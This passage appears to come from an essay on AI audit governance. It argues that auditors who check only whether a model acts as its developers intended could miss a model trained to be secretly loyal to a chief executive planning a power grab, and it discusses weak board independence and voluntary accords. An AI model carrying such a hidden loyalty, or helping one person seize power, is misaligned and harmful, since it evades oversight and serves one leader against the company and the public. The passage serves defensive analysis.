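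Most of this work is meant to catch models that act against their developers' intentions. A chief executive planning a power grab would want a model that obeyed him perfectly, so an auditor who checked only whether the model behaved as intended might find nothing wrong. To catch him, auditors would have to check whose intentions the model follows, examine the training data for signs of secret loyalty, and report to directors he can't dismiss.

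The board committee could receive such reports, but it will probably be less independent at Meta and SpaceX, whose leaders hold most of the votes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if a company gives their findings little weight in its decisions. Because the accord is voluntary, a leader who disliked an auditor's findings could end the arrangement, and in some companies nobody could overrule him.
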